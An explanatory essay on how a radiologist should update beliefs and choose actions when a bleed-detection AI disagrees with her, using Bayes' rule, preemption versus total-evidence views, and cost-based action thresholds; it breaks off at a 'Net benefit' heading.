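# Believing an AI's verdict and acting on it when errors have unequal costs

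## What is the difference between believing an AI's verdict and acting on it?

Some professionals now use AI systems that answer yes-or-no questions. The most visible example is in radiology, where software checks a scan for one condition and reports whether it found it. The AI's answer, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", is its verdict. When a person disagrees with a verdict, what they believe should depend on the evidence, but what they do should also depend on how bad each kind of error would be. They can therefore reasonably act on a verdict they believe is wrong.

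*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its clearances, and the difficulty lies in the cases where they disagreed.

A radiologist in an emergency department is reading the head scan of a patient who has had a fall and takes a blood thinner. The patient will go home if the scan is clear. The radiologist sees no bleeding, but the AI, which is more accurate than she is on average, flags a bleed. Should she defer to it?

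That question combines two things. One is her credence in a bleed, which is how probable she thinks it is on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is whether the hospital stops the patient's blood thinner and keeps him under observation or sends him home. The flag might raise her credence a good deal while she still thinks the scan is probably clear. Whether he should go home then depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which she can't learn from the scan.

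Writers on AI use the word "defer" for both believing a verdict and acting on it, which obscures the difference. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, treats deference as a matter of reasons for belief. On one view he examines, the output of a sufficiently reliable AI should replace the user's own reasons rather than be added to them. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, define disagreement by the course of action the clinician prefers, and under what they call the deference approach, the clinician should follow the course the AI suggests. One could accept deference in Lange's sense and reject it in theirs without contradiction. The 2022 essay *Deferring* separates questions of fact from questions of what to do, and warns that people who go along with someone's authority can end up believing what they had meant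 to use only as a working assumption.

Deferring to an AI in belief means moving one's credence toward its verdict because the AI gave it. Deferring in action means doing what the verdict calls for, whatever one believes. Deference in belief comes in degrees, since a credence can move part of the way, but the decision to discharge a patient is all or nothing.

### Four combinations

Believing a claim means taking it to be true, and disbelieving it means taking it to be false. People can act or not act on a claim whether they believe it or disbelieve it, and all four combinations occur in ordinary professional life.

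- Believe and act: an AI flags a clot in the lung, the radiologist looks again and sees it, and the patient starts on anticoagulants, drugs that keep blood from clotting.
- Believe and not act: a juror thinks the accused is probably guilty, and acquits.
- Disbelieve and act: a doctor thinks a patient has a stomach complaint, and admits him anyway because an AI has flagged a heart problem.
- Disbelieve and not act: an AI marks a normal membrane in the brain as a bleed, and the radiologist recognises the membrane and moves on.

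The juror's case is settled law in Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Lifchus* (1997), as amended in January 1998, offers trial judges model wording for explaining reasonable doubt. Under that wording, a juror who believes the accused is "probably guilty or likely guilty" must acquit, while one who is sure should convict, even without absolute certainty. A juror can therefore believe the accused is guilty but, not being sure, still have to acquit. The usual rationale is that convicting an innocent person is a worse error than acquitting a guilty one.

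Medicine has its own version. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old with a small lung clot and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. Their fictional AI recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, while the doctor prefers no drug treatment and close monitoring. Both take the clot to be there, so no amount of argument about the scan would bring them together. (They may well differ over other facts, such as how likely the drug is to make this patient bleed.)

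In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma imagine a 68-year-old whose symptoms fit either a severe cardiac condition or a less urgent gut problem. The physician thinks the gut problem is more likely and favours an outpatient appointment, while the AI advises immediate admission. Pozzi and Jongsma do not resolve the case, but they remark that medical decisions are rarely about facts alone. A doctor who keeps to her diagnosis can still consistently admit the patient, because sending someone home with a heart attack would be far worse than keeping them on a ward overnight unnecessarily.

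Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, sorted the false marks that three bleed-detection systems made on head scans at a Stockholm hospital. One system made 110 false marks. Of these, 85 were on the falx, the membrane between the halves of the brain, or on a venous sinus, a channel that drains blood from the brain. Human readers could often dismiss such marks at a glance.

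An agreement rate like the one from the lung-clot scans does not distinguish between these combinations. A radiologist who reports a clot because the flag convinced her and one who reports it as a precaution both count as agreeing. Most data on disagreement do not record belief and action separately, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did so in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Their 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, gave a probability for each possible finding on a slider, and then, for any finding they had not ruled out, said yes or no to treatment or follow-up. For the two main findings, the average probability was 23%, and the radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up 31% of the time. These averages alone do not show how often a radiologist recommended follow-up for a finding she thought unlikely.

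### The terms and the invented numbers

The radiologist and her AI are fictional, and so are their numbers, which stay the same in every later calculation.

In the first case, the AI flags a bleed, and her credence that the patient has one is 2%. In the second, the AI clears the scan, and her credence in a bleed is 60%.

Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to belief. Jackson (2020), in *The relationship between belief and credence*, describes the simple view that belief is credence above some threshold, and a lottery example that challenges it. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, a person should have a credence of 0.99 that any given ticket will lose. If 0.99 is enough for belief, she should believe this of every ticket and, combining those beliefs, believe that all the tickets will lose. Yet she knows that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the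 problem, because it recurs in a larger lottery. Some philosophers conclude that a high credence is not enough for belief, while others reject the step of combining the beliefs.

The dispute affects how to describe the radiologist, but not her arithmetic, which uses only credences. At 2%, she disbelieves that there is a bleed, in any everyday sense. At 60%, she hardly believes that there is one, because belief usually needs a credence well above one half. She is better described as withholding, or being undecided, which Jackson lists as a third attitude beside belief and disbelief. The four combinations leave out this attitude, although professionals must often act while undecided. They may also accept a verdict, which means using it as a premise for deciding what to do, whether or not they believe it.

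A miss is failing to act when the condition is present, here sending home a patient who is bleeding. A false alarm is acting when the condition is absent, here keeping a healthy patient in hospital and off his blood thinner. The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and in her case it is 20. That figure does not come from any study, but it should be well above 1 because a miss can do severe harm. The mock-jury study *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a similar case in which an AI flags a scan, the radiologist concludes that there is no bleeding, and the patient receives the clot-dissolving drug t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage.

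The expected cost of a choice is the cost of the error it risks times the probability of that error. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 20, then sending home a patient who has a 2% chance of a bleed has an expected cost of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The cost ratio determines the action threshold, the credence above which acting has the lower expected cost.

An AI's sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that it flags, and its specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it clears. Her AI scores 0.90 on both, so it flags 90 out of 100 patients with a bleed and wrongly flags 10 out of 100 without one. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, and 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a verdict multiplies the odds that the condition is present.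 A flag is 90/10 = 9 times as common among patients with a bleed as among those without, so it multiplies the odds of a bleed by 9. A clearance is 9 times as common among patients without a bleed as among those with one, so it divides the odds by 9.

### How the numbers compare with real ones

Four studies of bleed detection give a sense of scale. Järlevi and colleagues tested three systems on 3,902 emergency scans, and the best was made by Aidoc. Their human figures come from the on-call radiologist, usually a resident (a doctor still in specialist training). *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compares the AI with routine reports on 495 scans taken after doctors treated a stroke from inside the blood vessel. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* covers 2,153 scans and treats the attending radiologist's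 diagnosis as correct, which may make the residents look more accurate than they were. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compares three systems working alone with radiologists who had AI assistance. The last column is calculated from the AI's results.

| Study | AI: sensitivity, specificity | Humans: sensitivity, specificity | A flag multiplies the odds by about |
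|---|---|---|---|
| Järlevi and colleagues, best system | 90.3%, 99.0% | 86.4%, 99.4% | 86 |
| *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* | 95.9%, 84.6% | 91.9%, 96.3% | 6 |
| *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* | 84.0%, 94.4% | 96.4%, 99.6% | 15 |
| *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* | 95.9%, 87.4% | 98.9%, 99.8% | 8 |

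The invented factor of 9 is toward the low end of this range. Her 2% would suit someone who has a little doubt about the scan, but it is somewhat high for a scan she reads as clear. In Stockholm, about 0.6% of the scans that the on-call radiologist cleared turned out to show a bleed.

There is more reason to doubt the premise that the AI is more reliable than the radiologist. The AI did not beat the humans on both measures in any of the four studies. In the first two, it caught more bleeds but also raised more false alarms, so whether it was "more accurate" depends on which error one counts. (In Stockholm, the difference in bleeds caught was small enough to be chance.) In the other two, the humans did better on both measures. Evidence from elsewhere supports the premise. On the chest X-rays of Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients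 with a finding above patients without one, measured against the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI's superiority in the radiologist's case is therefore an assumption that a hospital would have to check for its own software, staff and patients.

### Errors that overlap

The arithmetic also requires that her errors and the AI's be independent given the truth. The AI must be as likely to catch a bleed she overlooks as one she sees, and its chance of falsely flagging a clear scan must not depend on how the scan looks to her.

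The Stockholm data suggest that the radiologist's errors and the AI systems' errors were not independent. The on-call radiologist missed 24 bleeds. The three systems caught 61%, 64% and 90% of all bleeds, so if the errors had been independent, they would have caught about 15, 15 and 22 of those 24. They caught 3, 3 and 17. The true overlap may be larger still, because nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three systems had cleared, and a bleed that everyone missed would have been counted as a clear scan. For chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues also found dependence between radiologists' readings and the AI's predictions, as one would expect when a person and a program examine the same image. They found that radiologists combined the two as if they were independent.

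*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* suggests the opposite, since the AI flagged all 12 bleeds the radiologists missed, and the radiologists caught all 45 the AI missed. But those radiologists had the AI's help, so this is a poor test of whether two separate readers fail on the same scans.

An AI's verdict is weaker evidence when the AI tends to miss the same cases as the doctor using it. Suppose a doctor's AI has a published record of catching 90 in 100 bleeds, but catches only 45 in 100 of the ones she misses, and wrongly flags 10 in 100 scans without a bleed. If it flagged a scan she had read as clear, the flag would multiply the odds of a bleed by 4.5, rather than the 9 its published accuracy would suggest.

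## How far should a disagreement with a more reliable AI change what one believes?

Under Bayes' rule, one's new odds are the odds one had before the verdict multiplied by the verdict's likelihood ratio. Before the AI flags the scan that the radiologist thinks is clear, her credence in a bleed is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 9, so her odds become 9 to 49, which is a credence of 9/(9 + 49), or about 15.5%. Her credence has risen almost eightfold, but she should still believe that there is no bleed.

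She suspects a bleed on the scan but is undecided, with a credence of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI's clearance of the scan divides those odds by 9, to 1 to 6. Her credence in a bleed falls to about 14.3%, so she now believes the AI.

An AI that is right about 90% of scans can still be wrong about most of the scans it flags when she is confident there is no bleed. Of 1,000 patients to whom she gives a 2% chance of bleeding, 20 are bleeding and 980 are not. The AI flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the 980, so only 18 of its 116 flags are correct. She should therefore go on disbelieving such a flag.

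She does not compare the AI's reliability with her own anywhere in this calculation. Her own reliability matters earlier, because 2% is the right starting point only if about 2 in 100 of the scans that look this clear to her contain a bleed. If the true figure is 10 in 100, she has been overconfident, and the same flag should raise her estimate of the chance of a bleed to 50%.

The quality of the AI matters too. A flag from the best system in the Stockholm study, which multiplies the odds by about 86, would raise her estimate from 2% to 64%, while one from the system in the study of treated stroke patients would raise it to only 11%. Both figures assume that the AI's errors are independent of hers. If her AI tends to miss the same bleeds as she does, so that its flag multiplies the odds by 4.5 instead of 9, her estimate should rise to only about 8%.

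### Preemption and total evidence

Philosophers have mostly approached the question by asking how to treat an authority. Linda Zagzebski defines an epistemic authority as someone whom a person conscientiously judges to be better than themselves at getting to the truth in some domain. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* explains that by "conscientiously" she means using one's faculties as well as one can. She argues for preemption, the view that one should adopt the authority's belief and let it replace one's own reasons on the matter. She adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had applied it to authorities that tell people what to do.

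Christoph Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy defend the rival total evidence view. According to the summary in *Epistemic deferral, gnoseology, and intellectual ethics*, they hold that an authority's reasons, however strong, never displace one's own. On this view, one should base one's belief on all of one's evidence, including the authority's disagreement.

If the radiologist let the AI's verdict preempt her reasons, she would put aside how the scan looks to her and believe that there is a bleed after the flag and none after the clearance. On the total evidence view, she would put the chance of a bleed near the Bayesian figures of 15.5% and 14.3%. So the two views give her the same belief about the cleared scan and opposite beliefs about the flagged one.

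The main case for preemption is the track-record argument, which Lange credits to Raz and Zagzebski. If an authority is right more often than you are, any compromise between its view and yours risks lowering your accuracy. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 scans and a doctor about 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right about 72 scans and wrong about 2. They disagree about the other 26, and the AI is right about 18 of those. A doctor who always sides with the AI gets 90 right. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 72 + 9 + 4 = 85.

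The argument fails once she can identify some of the disagreements in which she is more likely to be right. Suppose that in 6 of the 26 disagreements she has information the AI lacks, such as a scan from last year with the same bright spot in the same place, and that she is right in 5 of those 6. If she follows her own judgment in those 6 cases and the AI's in the rest, she gets 72 + 17 + 5 = 94 right, which is more than the AI gets, even though she is less reliable than the AI overall.

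A defender of preemption can reply that a verdict should replace only the reasons the authority has already taken into account, a limit Raz placed on his own thesis. This covers last year's scan but not the doctor's own reading of today's scan, which the AI has also examined. If some of her errors are independent of the AI's, her reading is still evidence after the AI gives its verdict. Preemption agrees with Bayes' rule only when the person's own view adds nothing to the authority's. A patient who cannot read scans is roughly in that position, and preemption is most plausible for laypeople like him.

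Radiologists' own judgments can add information to an AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues grouped chest X-rays by the probability their AI gave for a finding. Within each group, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities to the patients who had the finding. The AI alone ranked a patient with the finding above one without it 85% of the time, and an ideal combination of its prediction and the radiologist's report would have done so 88% of the time. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the patients' clinical histories, which the radiologists had seen and the AI had not. But radiologists would lose it if they replaced their own judgment with the AI's, as preemption requires.

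### Lange's four conditions

Lange accepts that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities, but he thinks preemption is a worse policy with them than with human experts. People may assume that a system with impressive statistics has already considered whatever they know. They can often spot a bad human expert by hesitation or muddled argument, but an AI's output usually offers no such signs. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict has no grounds she can examine for her conclusion.

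He therefore proposes a total evidence view, on which users should withhold deference to an AI, or revisit it, under any of four conditions:

- The question falls outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI, as when a system tested on adults reads a child's scan.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors. The Stockholm system that made most of its false marks on the falx or a venous sinus would meet this condition for flags in those places.
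- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees. The radiologist is by assumption less reliable than her AI, so her own dissent does not qualify, though a senior colleague's might.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider, such as last year's scan.

Lange writes that if none of the four conditions applies, the user defers. This default fits badly with the rest of his view. Suppose the radiologist's only reason to doubt the flag is her own reading of the same image. None of the conditions applies, so she should defer. Since Lange frames the choice as one between believing a claim and believing its negation, deferring means believing that there is a bleed. But he also defines his view as one on which she weighs the AI's output together with her own reasons, and doing that leaves her 15.5% confident that there is a bleed.

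One could reconcile the two by reading "defer" as "give the verdict a lot of weight", and Lange does describe the default as strong but open to defeat. The four conditions are then best read as reasons to change the likelihood ratio. For instance, a history of false marks on the falx lowers the factor by which a flag there should multiply the odds.

Lange doubts that many current systems would easily qualify as authorities. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools come close when they have been through rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

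### Is medical AI an authority at all?

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that medical AI is not an epistemic authority. They start from Dylan Popowicz's claim that a doctor's authority comes from having mastered a method of inquiry, which lets her tell a patient what counts as a good reason for believing something. They argue that the method of medicine looks for causes, and that doctors run randomised trials partly to find them, whereas machine learning only finds correlations in data. They conclude that AI should be a tool under the authority of medical practice.

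Alex London objects that doctors often don't know why their treatments work either. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without understanding its mechanism, and London thinks the ability to produce good results should count for more than the ability to explain them. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine treats such gaps in understanding as problems to solve. Following Ramón Alvarado, they add that accepting something merely because it works may mean acting on pragmatic rather than epistemic reasons.

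That reply is weaker for a yes-or-no question like the radiologist's. She wants to know whether there is a bleed, and if the AI is nine times as likely to flag a scan with a bleed as a clear one, its flag is evidence of a bleed even if the AI doesn't understand causes. Similarly, a high thermometer reading is a reason to believe that a patient has a fever, although a thermometer is not an authority on fever. If Kerasidou and Kerasidou are right that the AI is not an authority, that is a reason to reject preemption, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio of 9.

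### How radiologists update

The chest X-ray experiment also shows how far radiologists move toward an AI's estimates. Agarwal and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2023, and the latest version dates from August 2026. The AI is a 2019 model that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each finding.

The radiologists read cases from a pool of 324 patients, seeing the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Some read the same patient's case with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could measure how much the AI changed their assessments.

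Seeing the AI's prediction narrowed the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the AI's by 18.3%. But it did not bring the radiologists' probabilities closer, on average, to the pooled opinion of the five specialists, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%.

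The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. They also improved on cases where they had been unsure without the AI, and got worse where they had been confident that the finding was absent.

The radiologists' decisions about treatment or follow-up agreed with the specialists' opinion 73% of the time and followed much the same pattern. With the AI's help, radiologists made fewer wrong decisions on cases where they had been unsure, but more on cases where they had been confident of a clear result or where the AI was unsure. The researchers also compared the decisions with the probabilities to estimate how the radiologists weighed the two kinds of error. The median radiologist treated a miss as twice as costly as a false alarm, a cost ratio of 2.

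To explain the results, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives both sources a weight of 1 (*d* = *b* = 1). The radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI a weight of 0.26. With a weight of 0.26, a flag that ought to multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by about 1.8. Only 16% of participants said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust does not seem to explain the low weight.

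The AI made some readings worse because radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. Underweighting the AI can't explain this, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still gains something. If an AI gives a probability of 30% for a finding that 15% of patients have, that by itself is evidence for the finding. But if the radiologist can see a cloudy patch of the kind that usually leads this AI to give 70%, then 30% is surprisingly low, and she should become less confident that the finding is present. In 22.5% of readings, the correct update and the update that assumes independence went in opposite directions, and in those readings the AI made the radiologists' probabilities less accurate.

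Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A person who combines information correctly can't expect to do worse by seeing an AI's recommendation, since they can always ignore it, but the recommendation can harm someone who double-counts the evidence they share with the AI. In their model, a weak AI harms such a person when this overlap in evidence is moderate. When the overlap is high, it is better to let even a strong AI decide alone.

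Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the radiologists were reporting something other than their beliefs. Fear of a lawsuit, for example, could make radiologists reluctant to lower a probability once an AI had raised a concern. A rule on which they report the higher of the two probabilities fitted worse than the researchers' own model, and radiologists revised downward when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

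### How laypeople update

Agarwal and colleagues' AI gave probabilities, but the radiologist's gives only a verdict. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid tested a situation closer to hers in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), where the DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the AI's recommendations. They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how probable it was that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave a verdict of either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Either answer could determine a $6 bonus, so they had reason to report both honestly. About half learned how accurate the AI was, but this made little difference to how they revised their answers.

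Participants did not change their answer in 78.6% of the 60,252 usable rounds. The researchers estimated that, on average, agreement from the AI had no effect on people who already put the probability of "Over 21" above 0.620 when it recommended "Over 21", or below 0.310 when it recommended "Under 21". Only 46.7% of participants showed clear thresholds individually.

Bayes' rule has no such thresholds. The AI recommended "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If its errors were independent of the participant's, a participant who was 70% confident that someone was over 21 should have become about 87% confident after an "Over 21" recommendation. Participants seem to have treated agreement as a reason to stop thinking about the question rather than as further evidence.

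People who had been nearly certain changed their estimates a lot when the AI contradicted them. Participants who gave a 10% or lower probability that the person was over 21, and were then told "Over 21", moved from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Bayes' rule would have moved someone at 2.5% to about 7%. Participants whose estimates were just on the opposite side of 50% from the AI's answer moved by about 8 percentage points, when they should have moved by more than 20. Kovach and colleagues point out that these benchmarks hold only if the AI's recommendation is independent of what the participant saw, given the person's true age. That may not be the case, because both were looking at the same photograph.

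The large changes in belief may also have been more sensible than they look. Before hearing from the AI, participants were on the correct side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, so a participant who reported a probability of 2.5% was probably overconfident. The AI's disagreement was a good reason for them to become less confident, as it would be for a radiologist who said 2% but should have said 10%.

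A simple rule described these averages better than a weighted Bayes' rule like the one Agarwal and colleagues used. Under the simple rule, people who already lean the AI's way keep their estimate, and everyone else moves theirs 56% of the way toward one half. A verdict can therefore make people less sure of their own view but can never persuade them to adopt the AI's.

The table applies both fitted rules to the radiologist. They come from other tasks and other people, so the figures are only illustrations.

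| Case | Bayes' rule | Weights from Agarwal and colleagues | Rule from Kovach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, starting from 2% | 15.5% | 5% | 29% |
| Clearance, starting from 60% | 14.3% | 45% | 54% |

For the clearance, both rules leave the radiologist undecided when she should believe the AI. For the flag, they err in opposite directions. It isn't clear which rule is the better guide to a radiologist who sees only a verdict, because one experiment tested professionals who saw probabilities and the other tested amateurs who saw verdicts.

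### Preemption as a rule for action

Many people combine an AI's view with their own so badly that they might do better to just follow the AI. In the photograph experiment, the AI was right 76.3% of the time, while participants' final answers were on the correct side of one half 66.2% of the time. The AI was more accurate than 91% of participants even after they had heard its recommendation, so nearly all of them would have scored higher by following it every time. The track-record argument is therefore strong for people who lack the skill to tell when they are right and the AI is wrong.

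The argument that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons is stronger for action than for belief. Raz's own example was arbitration. Two people who cannot settle a dispute take it to an arbitrator, and her decision replaces the arguments they came with. If either of them could reopen the matter by repeating those arguments, arbitration would be pointless. They can carry out her decision while thinking it mistaken, because they needed the dispute to end. Forming a belief does not require ending a dispute, and evidence is still evidence after someone better qualified has looked at it.

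A hospital could likewise adopt a rule that every patient with a flagged scan stays overnight. The radiologist could follow the rule with a credence of 15.5%, without pretending to herself that she sees a bleed. Her not pretending has some value. *Epistemic deferral, gnoseology, and intellectual ethics* cites Allan Hazlett's argument that a group is more reliable when its members form their own beliefs. If every radiologist in a department believed every AI verdict, none of them could notice that the AI had started to fail.

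The results for chest X-rays support a more selective rule. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, how serious an error would be and the cost of a radiologist's time. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction, and few to a radiologist who had. The AI alone did best when it was confident that a finding was absent, and unaided radiologists did better than the AI when it was unsure. For airspace opacity, a common finding, the policy involved a radiologist in 51% of cases when a miss was very serious.

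Accuracy alone could not justify the overnight rule. When the radiologist is almost sure a scan is clear, about 85% of the AI's flags are false, so a hospital that counted every error equally would send the flagged patients home. Keeping them in requires an action threshold below 15.5%, and whether the threshold should be that low depends on how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to keep a patient without one overnight.

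## When do unequal costs require acting on a verdict one thinks is wrong?

After the AI flags the scan, the radiologist puts the chance of a bleed at 15.5%. She still believes the scan is clear, but she has to decide whether to keep the patient in hospital or send him home. Either choice could be a mistake, so she should weigh how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be.

Call her credence in a bleed *p*. If she keeps him, she makes a mistake only if he has no bleed, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. If she sends him home, she makes a mistake only if he has one. So:

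- expected cost of keeping him = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm
- expected cost of sending him home = *p* × cost of a miss

At low credences it is cheaper to send him home, and at high ones it is cheaper to keep him. The action threshold is the value of *p* at which the two costs are equal:

(1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm = *p* × cost of a miss

Solving for *p* gives:

action threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

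In her case a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 20, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Her credence of 15.5% is more than three times that. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of 0.155 × 20 = 3.1, while keeping him has an expected cost of 0.845 × 1 = 0.845. She should therefore act on the flag and keep him, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

When the AI clears the scan on which she suspected a bleed, her credence in a bleed falls from 60% to 14.3%, so she now agrees with the AI. But 14.3% is also above the threshold for keeping a patient. Sending this patient home would have an expected cost of 2.9, against 0.9 for keeping him, so she should keep him even though she believes the verdict. In both cases she is about 85% sure that there is no bleed, and she would need to be more than 95% sure to send someone home.

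Unequal costs should change a person's threshold for acting without affecting her credence. A radiologist who dreads missing a bleed might persuade herself that a scan looks suspicious, when she only needs to act at a lower probability of a bleed. Small language models make this mistake too. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six of them for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out of a course, and then gave them the same evidence with costs attached. The models changed their probabilities even though only the costs were new. They also chose actions that their own stated probabilities did not support, until the researchers trained them on the threshold rule.

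### How strong a verdict has to be

Acting is the better choice whenever the odds of a bleed are better than 1 to the cost ratio, which here is 1 to 20. The radiologist's odds before the flag are 1 to 49, so a flag has to multiply them by more than 49/20, or about 2.5, to change what she should do. It has to multiply them by 49 to bring her credence to one half, and by 441 to make her 90% confident of a bleed.

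If a flag has a factor between 2.5 and 49, she should keep the patient even though she still thinks he probably has no bleed. The upper end of this range is the lower end times the cost ratio, whatever credence she starts from. So the more unequal the costs, the more often she should act on a flag she disbelieves.

In the four studies of bleed detection, a flag multiplied the odds of a bleed by about 6, 8, 15 and 86. Any of these increases would be enough to change her action, but only the factor of 86 would make her think a bleed is more likely than not.

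A clearance has to be much stronger to change her action than to change her belief. She starts out thinking the patient with the suspicious scan is 60% likely to be bleeding, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A clearance that divides those odds by 1.5 would leave her undecided about whether the patient is bleeding, but it would have to divide them by at least 30 to justify sending the patient home. Her AI's clearance divides them by 9. Given the sensitivities and specificities in the four studies, a clearance from one of those systems would divide the odds by between 6 and 21, so none would justify discharging the patient.

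The result for the flagged scan is less secure because it depends on how sure she was that the scan was clear. If her starting credence in a bleed had been below about 0.55%, a flag with a factor of 9 would have left her below the threshold. Starting from 0.6%, the share of bleeds among the scans that the on-call radiologist cleared in Stockholm, the flag would raise her credence to 5.2%, just above the threshold. If the AI tended to miss the same bleeds as she does, and the factor was therefore only 4.5, her credence would rise to just 2.6% and she should send the patient home. A hospital therefore can't assume that its radiologists should act on every flag they disbelieve. It needs to know how often they are wrong about scans that look clear, and how many of those errors the AI catches.

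### When a false alarm is the worse error

Suppose instead that the patient has an artificial heart valve and is likely to have a stroke if he stops his blood thinner, while any bleed the AI might have found would be too small to do much harm. A false alarm is now 20 times as harmful as a miss, so the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

The radiologist sees the same scan, gets the same flag and again has a credence of 15.5%. But keeping the patient off his blood thinner now has an expected cost of 16.9, while sending him home on it has one of less than 0.2, so she should send him home. The same disagreement with the AI therefore calls for opposite actions in the two cases, and she can't tell which action is right from the scan or the AI's accuracy.

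With these costs, she can believe a flag without it changing what she should do. The flag would have to multiply her odds of a bleed by 980 to reach the threshold. If it multiplied them by 500, she would be 91% confident of a bleed and should still send him home, just as a juror who thinks the accused is probably guilty should still acquit.

### The rule in medicine

*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) credits the medical version of the rule to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. They wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treatment to a patient who does not. B is the cost of a miss and H is the cost of a false alarm, so B/H is the cost ratio.

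Their version shows that the cost of a miss depends on how much treatment would have helped, not just on how bad the disease is. If doctors could do nothing for a bleeding patient, B would be zero and they would have no reason to keep him in the hospital, however deadly the bleed.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but, in 1% of patients, causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

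The 2017 paper adds the chance that treatment fails, which it says the original rule left out. A simple way to include it is to use the average benefit of treatment. If observation in hospital helped only half of the bleeding patients, a miss would cost 10 on average instead of 20. The radiologist's threshold would rise to 9.1%, and she should still keep both patients in hospital. Pauker and Kassirer extended their own rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adding thresholds for when to order another test before deciding.

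Radiologists report breast scans every day using BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's (ACR) standard system, which sorts findings by how likely they are to be cancer. In the current edition, ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists follow-up, typically after six months, for a "probably benign" finding, which has up to a 2% likelihood of cancer. Above 2%, it lists tissue diagnosis, usually a biopsy. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) confirm in *BI-RADS v2025* that the new edition keeps the established probability thresholds for management.

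A radiologist who follows BI-RADS therefore recommends biopsies for many findings that she believes are harmless. The "low suspicion" category, just above the biopsy threshold, covers findings with a 2% to 10% chance of cancer. Minichetti and colleagues cite studies of breast MRI in which 2.5% to 14.2% of the biopsies recommended in this category found cancer, so at least 85% did not.

If 2% is read as an action threshold, it implies a cost ratio of 49. But the ACR's form does not derive the 2% from costs, and wrongly waiting leads to a delayed diagnosis, because the woman returns for another scan. Radiologists seem able to stay below the threshold. AuntMinnie's *6-month follow-up effective for BI-RADS 3 mammo findings* (2020) reports a study of more than 40,000 patients in which fewer than 2% of the women with a "probably benign" finding turned out to have cancer.

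### Net benefit

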